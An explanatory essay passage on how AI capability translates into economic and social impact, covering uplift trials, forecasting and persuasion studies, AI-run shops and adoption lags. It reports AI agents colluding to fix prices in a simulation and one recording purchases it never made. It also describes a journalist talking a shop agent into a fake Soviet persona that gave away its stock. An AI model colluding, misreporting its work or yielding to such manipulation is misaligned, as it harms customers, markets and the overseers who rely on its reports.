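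The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.

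Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Using a Bayesian model, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval, which under the model has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true figure, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but it is quite possible that there is none, and a tenfold benefit is very unlikely for novices using these AI models. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

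This fits the view that knowledge is only part of what a novice lacks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what hands should do. But the trial doesn't show that manual skill was what limited them. The researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded at it, and AI seemed to help, with 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeding. On another task the models often recommended the wrong materials, which is a failure of knowledge. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones that make fewer such errors could help more.

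Novices may also be the wrong people to measure. Hong and colleagues point out that they often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. A trained biologist can do both and needs much less help with the manual work.

### Hiring or persuading people to act

An AI without a body could also pay or persuade skilled people to act for it, much as company directors get factories built, usually without laying any bricks themselves. This is a strong objection to the claim that acting requires a body of one's own. The objection doesn't bear on whether learning or understanding requires a body, since people don't learn what a tight joint feels like by hiring a plumber.

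The trial by Hong and colleagues tests only a weak version of this arrangement. Its participants were novices who decided when to consult the AI and whether to follow its advice. An AI with a budget could hire professionals, who already have the skill that a written answer fails to convey, so lacking a body may be only a minor handicap for ordinary work such as repairs or deliveries.

An AI that hired people to do physical work would still need to know whether they had done it properly. It would depend on photographs, measurements and workers' reports, any of which can be wrong or dishonest. A person visiting the site might notice a problem that nobody thought to photograph. Workers can also refuse a job or report a suspicious one, and an experiment takes just as long when an AI orders it. A system confined to abstract domains can't, by definition, hire anyone.

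Human labour is also much harder to multiply than software. A company can copy a model ten thousand times in an afternoon, but it has to find and pay enough cleaners to clean ten thousand kitchens. Reliable robots would remove much of that limit, so a robot that could fold anyone's laundry would probably matter more to the economy than an AI that could hire someone to fold it.

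## Whether competence in human affairs requires taking part in a society

An AI that hires people to do its physical work has to deal with them, which could be harder than a physical task such as doing laundry. It has to realise, for example, that a builder who says "I'll see what I can do" is probably turning the job down. Nobody has written a complete set of rules for such cases. People seem to learn to handle them by growing up in a society, so an AI that has never belonged to one might always handle them badly.

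### Collins's argument from immersion

In the early 1970s Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded using written descriptions alone, and every one that did succeed had been in touch with someone who had a working laser. The papers left out tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down.

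Collins later developed an argument about machines, which runs roughly as follows:

1. No set of rules fully specifies how to speak or behave well, because the same words can be friendly in one setting and rude in another, and conventions keep changing.
2. Members of a community can tell what is appropriate, mostly without being able to explain how.
3. This knowledge belongs to the community more than to any individual. A cyclist can learn to balance alone, but has to learn a city's traffic habits from the other people on the road, and learn new ones after moving abroad.
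4. So a machine can match a member's fluency and judgement only if it takes part in the community's life.

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins predicted that no computer would be fluent in a human language, or pass a severe Turing test, unless it was fully embedded in human society. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

Dreyfus argued that a learner needs something like a human body. Collins replied in 1996 with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, but she spoke eloquently and had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Collins concluded that a community needs bodies to develop its language, while an individual needs only enough of a body to take part in conversation. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings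 and a body that people moved around, so she had much in common with the people she talked to. Her case can't settle the dispute, but language models' competence with words for physical things favours Collins.

Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do, without practising it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing physics himself. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered seven technical questions, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which of the two was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

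A language model looks like an extreme case of interactional expertise, but Collins thought that people acquire this expertise through conversation and that reading isn't enough. His example is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, which linked gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a serious paper by a famous physicist, but specialists had stopped believing Weber's results years earlier and ignored it.

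### Henrich and Chollet on culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the related argument that humans owe their evolutionary success more to large, connected groups that preserve and improve a culture than to individual intelligence. He argues that individuals are not very good at working out how to survive. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills, stranded in the Australian interior, lived on nardoo, a fern that local people ate safely because they prepared it in a way that dealt with a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers skipped part of this preparation and grew weaker while eating large amounts. According to Henrich, such methods accumulate over generations because people copy skilled members of their group, usually without understanding why each step matters.

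If Henrich is right, a brilliant machine that started from nothing might be as helpless as the explorers. But a machine that was exceptionally good at learning from people's work could achieve a lot without reasoning better than they do, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of that work.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later designed the first ARC puzzles, applied similar ideas directly to AI in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017):

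1. A brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and other people. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not last long.
2. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional things, so something other than brainpower limits what they can do.
3. Human abilities have grown enormously over thousands of years while brains have hardly changed. The growth came from language, books, tools and institutions.
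4. So most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and a single superior brain could not run far ahead of it.

The premises make a good case that a mind needs civilisation's tools, but they don't show that it has to belong to the civilisation. A language model can use libraries, programming languages and search engines that people built for themselves. The third premise also leaves out the brain's contribution. A chimpanzee raised in a human household, with the same books and tools, doesn't learn to read.

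### What language models have learned without membership

Language models are fluent in dozens of languages, though no model has ever belonged to a community. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that when GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, judges in five-minute text conversations picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. This doesn't strictly refute Collins's prediction, because his severe test would last longer and have tougher judges. But the premise that fluency requires taking part in a society looks false for ordinary written language.

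Collins's defenders can reply that the training text is a record of conversation, with its arguments, jokes and apologies, so a model has been immersed. That is plausible, but it drops the requirement of membership, because the model learned without anyone having to accept it, rely on it or correct its manners. This leaves the weaker and more believable claim that a model's judgement will be worst where the record is missing or out of date. Collins wrote about physicists ignoring Weber's paper, so the record available to a current model can include that, but it is less likely to show which of this year's papers insiders are quietly ignoring.

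Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025) that large models belong with print, markets and bureaucracies, and that treating them as intelligent agents is a mistake. In their account, societies have long condensed what many people know into forms others can use, such as market prices and official statistics. Large models do this with text and images, losing some of the detail. On this view, a model, like a library, is not the kind of thing that could be a member of society.

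The cultural-technology view explains well how a model can hold so much knowledge about people without having lived among them, but not as well how models trained against a verifier produced proofs nobody had written. It also gives little guidance about a model that a firm has set up to send messages and spend money, because the important question then is what the model will do.

### What remains unwritten

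The laser papers left out some details they could easily have included, because scientists kept them from rivals or didn't realise readers would need them. Other knowledge was harder to write down because nobody knew they had it. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and some builders used a short one only because of how they had arranged the parts.

Firms have plenty of both kinds of knowledge. An experienced employee may know which customers say "urgent" only when they mean it, or which rule everyone ignores at the end of the quarter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI developers will therefore have to learn by trial and error in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Firms may also be unwilling to share sensitive data with AI companies, so developers won't automatically be able to use what they learn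 at one firm in the next.

Much of this knowledge is unwritten only because nobody had a reason to write it down. A firm that let an AI read its messages and sit in on its meetings would capture a good deal of it. Knowledge that people don't know they have is harder to capture, though an AI that watched many cases might notice the pattern before they did.

### A prediction about the limits of skill

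Forecasting political events and persuading people both seem to require a feel for human behaviour, and both have measurable results. Narayanan and Kapoor chose them for their 2025 prediction, though, because they think games give a misleading impression of how far AI could surpass people. Chess rewards very fast calculation, which few real tasks require. In many other tasks, they argue, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because events are partly random, and people already perform close to the limit. If a perfect forecaster would still call 15 elections in 100 wrong and trained people call 16 wrong, more computing power could prevent at most one error per 100 elections.

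In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They give no time frame and don't specify how large a margin would count as meaningful. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience.

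Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their prediction about forecasting in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after the blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters. They reply that the limit isn't biological or fixed, since better polling can improve everyone's forecasts and AI tools can improve people's. This makes the prediction harder to refute, because if the human team may use the AI it is competing against, the AI wins only when people make its forecasts worse.

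### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson analysed the spring 2026 round in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, and combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. Over 99 questions, the bots lost by an average of 1.25 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. In mid-2025 they had lost by 20 points.

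The summer round was closer still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The scale is logarithmic, so a loss of 20 points means, very roughly, that the bots gave 18 per cent less probability to what happened, and a loss of 0.26 points means about a quarter of 1 per cent less. Four professionals still beat every bot, although people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

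Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the superforecasters were clearly ahead early in 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, against about 0.059 for the best AI. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so these scores are equivalent to always giving the correct outcome a probability of 80 and 76 per cent respectively. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, found that AI had matched the superforecasters. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan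 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournament wins "exhibition results" in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He still thinks models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people get from living, but he now thinks this matters less for forecasting, because people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

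Forecasting also resembles a formal domain more than it seems to. Events eventually show which forecasts were right, and developers can test a bot repeatedly on the same past event, giving it only the information available beforehand and comparing the results of different instructions. A person can't repeat a forecast this way after learning the outcome.

The forecasting prediction has held so far, since a tie isn't a meaningful win. The tournaments are an inexact test of it, because they mix geopolitics with questions about company results, sport and much else. They also can't yet show whether Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is correct. If people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then stay level, but otherwise it should overtake them. The bots' one-point gain between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, so it will take several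 more rounds to see which is happening.

AI also lags on conditional questions. These matter to governments, which usually want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

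### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control, and how much further AI moved them.

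| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

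The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool didn't improve their persuasiveness by a statistically significant amount.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Human slowness therefore accounts for most or all of the gap, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it is irrelevant in most areas outside games.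 Even champion debaters were far less persuasive than a text conversation allows.

But people give up nothing when they change an opinion in a survey, so these three experiments don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. The fourth experiment comes a little closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

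Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of evidence in 2025. Discussing an earlier test in which AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Their objection is stronger with £1 at stake. Someone who gives 21 pence to children in need hasn't clearly acted against their own interest, so the result is little evidence of whether an AI could talk an employee into handing over a password. That part of the prediction is untested, and it will be hard to test ethically because a convincing experiment would have to put people at risk of real harm.

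The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation probably wouldn't decide how somebody votes the following year. But people talk to chatbots far more often than to canvassers, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

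All the participants were talking to strangers. Collins's argument may be strongest for people who know each other, because a doctor texting a patient, or a friend texting a friend, can draw on years of shared history that neither the AI nor the debaters had.

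## What institutions add to a capable system and what they hold back

A doctor who texts a patient has a licence to prescribe drugs, access to the patient's records and an employer that pays compensation if she makes a serious mistake. None of this makes her better at diagnosis, but she could hardly treat anyone without it. An AI system that diagnosed as well as she does would still need a hospital or some other institution to provide these things.

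### What an institution provides

The table lists six things that reasoning alone does not provide, using the example of an airline that sets up an AI agent to help passengers.

| What the airline provides | What the agent can then do |
|---|---|
| Permission to act | Rebook a passenger, where before it could only explain how to rebook |
| Money | Pay for hotel rooms after a cancelled flight |
| Private data | Find out which passengers will miss a connection |
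| Trust | Send instructions that staff follow without checking each one |
| Someone liable for mistakes | Make promises that a passenger can enforce |
| Feedback from use | Learn which rebookings passengers accepted |

A manager can grant permission, money and data in an afternoon. Trust takes longer, because people usually want to see a system work before they stop checking it. Feedback can be slow too. A theorem prover checks a proof within seconds, but an airline may not find out for weeks that it sent a passenger to the wrong city.

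In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Holding airlines liable makes chatbots riskier for them, but it also gives passengers more reason to rely on a chatbot's answers.

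A system doesn't always need an institution's consent. An AI that works openly needs somebody to grant it data and money, but one that can break into a bank's computers can take both without permission.

### A shop with an AI manager

In 2025 Anthropic gave a model several of these things at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. It could also pay people from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, by the hour to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails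 reached no one outside the experiment.

A budget and a workforce let Claudius do things that a chatbot can't. It found suppliers for specialist products that employees requested, and set up a pre-order service. But the shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

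Anthropic thinks the model made these mistakes because its training to be helpful made it too willing to please customers, and because it lacked proper tools for tracking the business. The mistakes did not come from a shortage of advanced reasoning.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models, in which weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius now had software to keep track of customers and could always see what it had paid for an item. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

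Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic made a second AI agent the chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But this agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as the first agent and had many of the same weaknesses. Human organisations are reliable partly because colleagues make different mistakes, and the mistakes of two copies of one model differ much less.

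Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. The company had withheld access to a payment system from Claudius so that it would check with a person before buying anything. People also caught its legal mistakes. For example, both agents were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

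A test at the Wall Street Journal shows what can happen with more authority and less friendly customers. At first a person had to approve each order, but later Claudius could spend up to $80 at a time from a $1,000 budget. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the reporter's own account, says that Claudius followed its rules strictly while only a handful of staff could message it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one of them convinced it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything was free. It gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000.

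Newer agents are harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one that Andon Labs tested with about 25 Fortune journalists in 2026. The agent refused an order backed by a forged letter, but it still lost track of several orders when many requests came in together. It also recorded purchases it hadn't made.

### Larger shops

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude, $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that about $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in roughly $20,000, about as much as the AI alone had cost. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

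The shop has probably lost more than the $40,000 fall in its balance. It also took in $20,000, so it has spent about $60,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If rent and AI costs both came out of the budget, they would make up nearly all of the $60,000 and leave almost nothing for stock and the wages of three employees. Andon Labs presumably pays some of the bills separately.

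Luna also needs a lot of help from people. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, as *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports. After Andon Labs told it to look up the policy, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and, as etailment reports, has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes one clerk as saying "It's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

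Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an AI called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, has done no better. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). The café opened in mid-April, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

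AI agents do much better in simulation. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. When it competed with other agents, it got them to fix prices. Price fixing is illegal for real companies, so they could not legally earn some of the profit available in a simulation.

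The shops are weak evidence about AI's ability as a manager, because nobody has put a human in charge of a similar shop for comparison, and a boutique on an expensive street might lose money under any manager. The shops are better evidence that giving a capable model a budget and authority over staff isn't enough to make a business profitable.

### Medical advice and the people who use it

More often a person makes the decision and uses AI for advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be causing it and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control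 group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home.

Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5 per cent and 44.2 per cent. These people were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group did nearly half the time.

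The transcripts show why users didn't get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. Users often left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Users then failed to distinguish many of these correct suggestions from the wrong ones. So even a model with perfect medical knowledge would have lost much of its advantage, unless it also got better at asking questions and stating its conclusions clearly.

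The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at both. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache can describe it in more detail than the researchers' text did. But the gap is large, and a test of medical knowledge would not have shown it.

Doctors are better placed to judge an AI's advice, but Epic's sepsis alarm shows that expertise is not enough when the advice is poor. Epic reported that the alarm scored between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own tests. The score is the probability that the alarm ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a score of only 0.63 for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alarm raised alerts for 18 per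 cent of all hospital stays there, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Those figures are for an old version of the tool. Epic revised it in 2022 to rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and now advises hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. The hospital's data and independent feedback from the tool's use exposed a fault that Epic had missed in its own validation.

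A sepsis alarm can also help. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed another alarm in five American hospitals. Among the sepsis patients it flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This comparison adjusts for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may have responded faster on wards that were better staffed. If the benefit is real, it came from the alarm and a prompt response together.

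### More code than software

Software developers adopted AI earlier than most professions, and their output is easy to count. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters added several times as much code as usual in the first month, but the increase had disappeared by the third. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by about 30 per cent and the complexity of the code by about 40 per cent, and both stayed high. Complex code is slower to change, which probably helps explain why the gain faded.

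Coding tools have improved enormously since then, but a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang still finds that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not increase correspondingly (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding but produced only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra coding may be a real improvement, if each release contains more, and some may have produced code that nobody needed. Developers also have to review changes, test them and decide when a product is ready, and a tool that writes code faster can leave them with more of this work.

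Customers don't get more time to use software when a company releases more of it, which limits downloads. Download figures also miss some kinds of value, such as fewer crashes or software that a firm writes only for itself. Still, the study suggests that even in a formal domain, where AI is strongest, most of the extra activity has not yet reached users.

### Electric motors in factories

Factory owners faced a similar problem when they first bought electric motors, as the economic historian Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines therefore had to stand close to a shaft, even if this meant carrying materials back and forth between them. Factories had several floors to limit the length of the shafts, and the whole system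 had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

Many factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. An owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in a cheaper single-storey building, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. This required a new layout, often a new factory, and engineers and managers who had learned how to design them.

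The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David links roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors. The delay was partly rational, because existing factories still made money, electricity was expensive at first, and an owner who rebuilt early would have thrown away a building with years of use left.

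The developers who write code faster while review and release stay the same are in roughly the position of a factory owner who replaced only the engine. But firms can start using an AI model over the internet without a new building, and they can reorganise a department faster than they can rebuild a factory. David's account gives good reason to expect the largest gains after reorganisation, but it is weak evidence that AI will take forty years, since it is one case with unusually expensive equipment.

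### Firms with no old organisation to change

David's account also supports a more optimistic argument. The industries that adopted separate motors first were growing quickly and building new factories anyway. A new firm that organises itself around AI would have the same advantage and could take customers from established firms without waiting for them to change.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that the danger to established companies comes from "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them at all". He thinks AI could run a vending machine business now, a company like Walmart in about two years, and health care in about five. His shops support only the first of these estimates, and he acknowledges that AI does better at simpler operations. Slashdot reports that Andon Labs now offers other people its platform for running businesses with AI, so he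 also has a commercial interest.

The evidence is stronger that a small new firm can grow very fast by selling AI. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, with a staff of about 300. Few software companies have grown that quickly. But most of its users work in older organisations with their own reviews and release schedules. Anysphere's revenue shows that customers will pay for faster coding, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results suggest that they still miss out on much of the benefit.

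New firms also can't avoid outside institutions. A bank built around AI could design its offices and software from scratch, but it would still need a licence and the trust of depositors. The counterargument is therefore most convincing for products that customers can try cheaply and leave easily, and there is not yet much evidence for it in fields such as banking or medicine.

### When a firm can remove a human check

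Money, permission and private data mainly multiply a system's effect. Money and permission let one model carry out thousands of decisions, and private data helps fit those decisions to the case. They also multiply mistakes, as the Wall Street Journal found. Liability, required approvals and old routines mainly limit the effect, but they can also make a system more useful. Claudius, for example, did better once it had to follow a procedure. Trust and feedback can either increase or limit the effect. People who trust a good alarm treat patients sooner, and feedback may lead a firm to give an AI more authority or take some away.

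A simple calculation shows why firms keep some limits long after a model has improved. Suppose that an AI makes a mistake in a fraction e of its decisions, that each mistake costs L, and that a person who would catch every mistake costs c per decision. The check is worth paying for as long as

e × L > c

Suppose an AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and checking each decision costs $3. For a refund, where a mistake costs $50, the expected loss is $1, so the firm saves money by dropping the check. For a loan, where a mistake costs $20,000, the expected loss is $400, so the firm should keep the check until the error rate falls below 0.015 per cent. Cutting the AI's mistakes to a tenth could greatly improve its test scores without changing who approves the loans.

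The firm also has to measure the error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.015 per cent, the firm would need to see about 20,000 loan decisions in a row without a mistake, and it can take years to discover that a loan was bad.

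## How long it takes for capability to become impact

There are several delays between a better test score and a richer economy. For example, a bank may wait years to find out whether an AI approved good loans. A system that is excellent at formal problems may also take time to become good at open-ended work, where nobody has written down exactly what counts as a right answer. People and firms then take time to start using it, and that use takes time to affect anything economists measure, such as profits, wages or national output.

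These three lags overlap, since some firms start using a system while it is still bad at the work. They also have different causes, so better training could make a system more skilful without speeding up its effect on wages.

### The lags in programming

The delay between capability and impact is easiest to date in programming. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had reached a rating of 2,727 on Codeforces, a programming contest website, which put it ahead of more than 99 per cent of the site's human competitors. Most software work lacks the exact instructions and automatic tests that come with contest problems. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which experienced developers worked on their own projects with the AI tools of early 2025. The tools made them about 19 per cent slower, largely because of the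 time they spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results.

This had apparently changed by the second half of 2025. A reader commenting on Hanson's 2026 essay on Overcoming Bias estimates that many software engineers had realised about a year earlier that AI agents should have large effects on their work, and that the more alert executives began to adapt about six months after that. One reader's impression is weak evidence for a date, but the trial makes a much earlier date unlikely.

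The table uses these dates, along with Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that coding activity has grown far more than releases or downloads.

| Lag | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From contest problems to open-ended programming | December 2024 | Second half of 2025 | About a year |
| From skill to use | Second half of 2025 | During 2026 for many developers, not yet for many firms | Under a year for the fastest |
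| From use to measured effect | During 2026 | Not yet, for downloads or coders' pay | Unknown |

Programming is probably one of the faster fields, because developers can test AI-written code themselves and don't need a licence to try a new tool. Law looks slower. GPT-4 reportedly did very well on the bar exam in 2023, but Frey recounts that in spring 2026 the prestigious New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion full of citations that an AI had made up. The opposing lawyers noticed before the firm did. The filing shows that, three years after the exam result, lawyers still can't rely on models without checking their work, though one bad filing doesn't show that models can't do legal work.

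AI can have an effect quickly within a single firm. Frey cites a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent on average, with much larger gains for novices and little benefit for the most experienced staff. The work was standardised, so good answers were easy to tell from bad ones.

### How far thought can replace experiment

In science, an AI system often can't become skilled at open-ended work just by practising on a computer, because it has to wait for experiments. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, thinks that people who expect very sudden change forget about this wait. In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, he gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

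Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. New experiments have to run at the speed of a living cell. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

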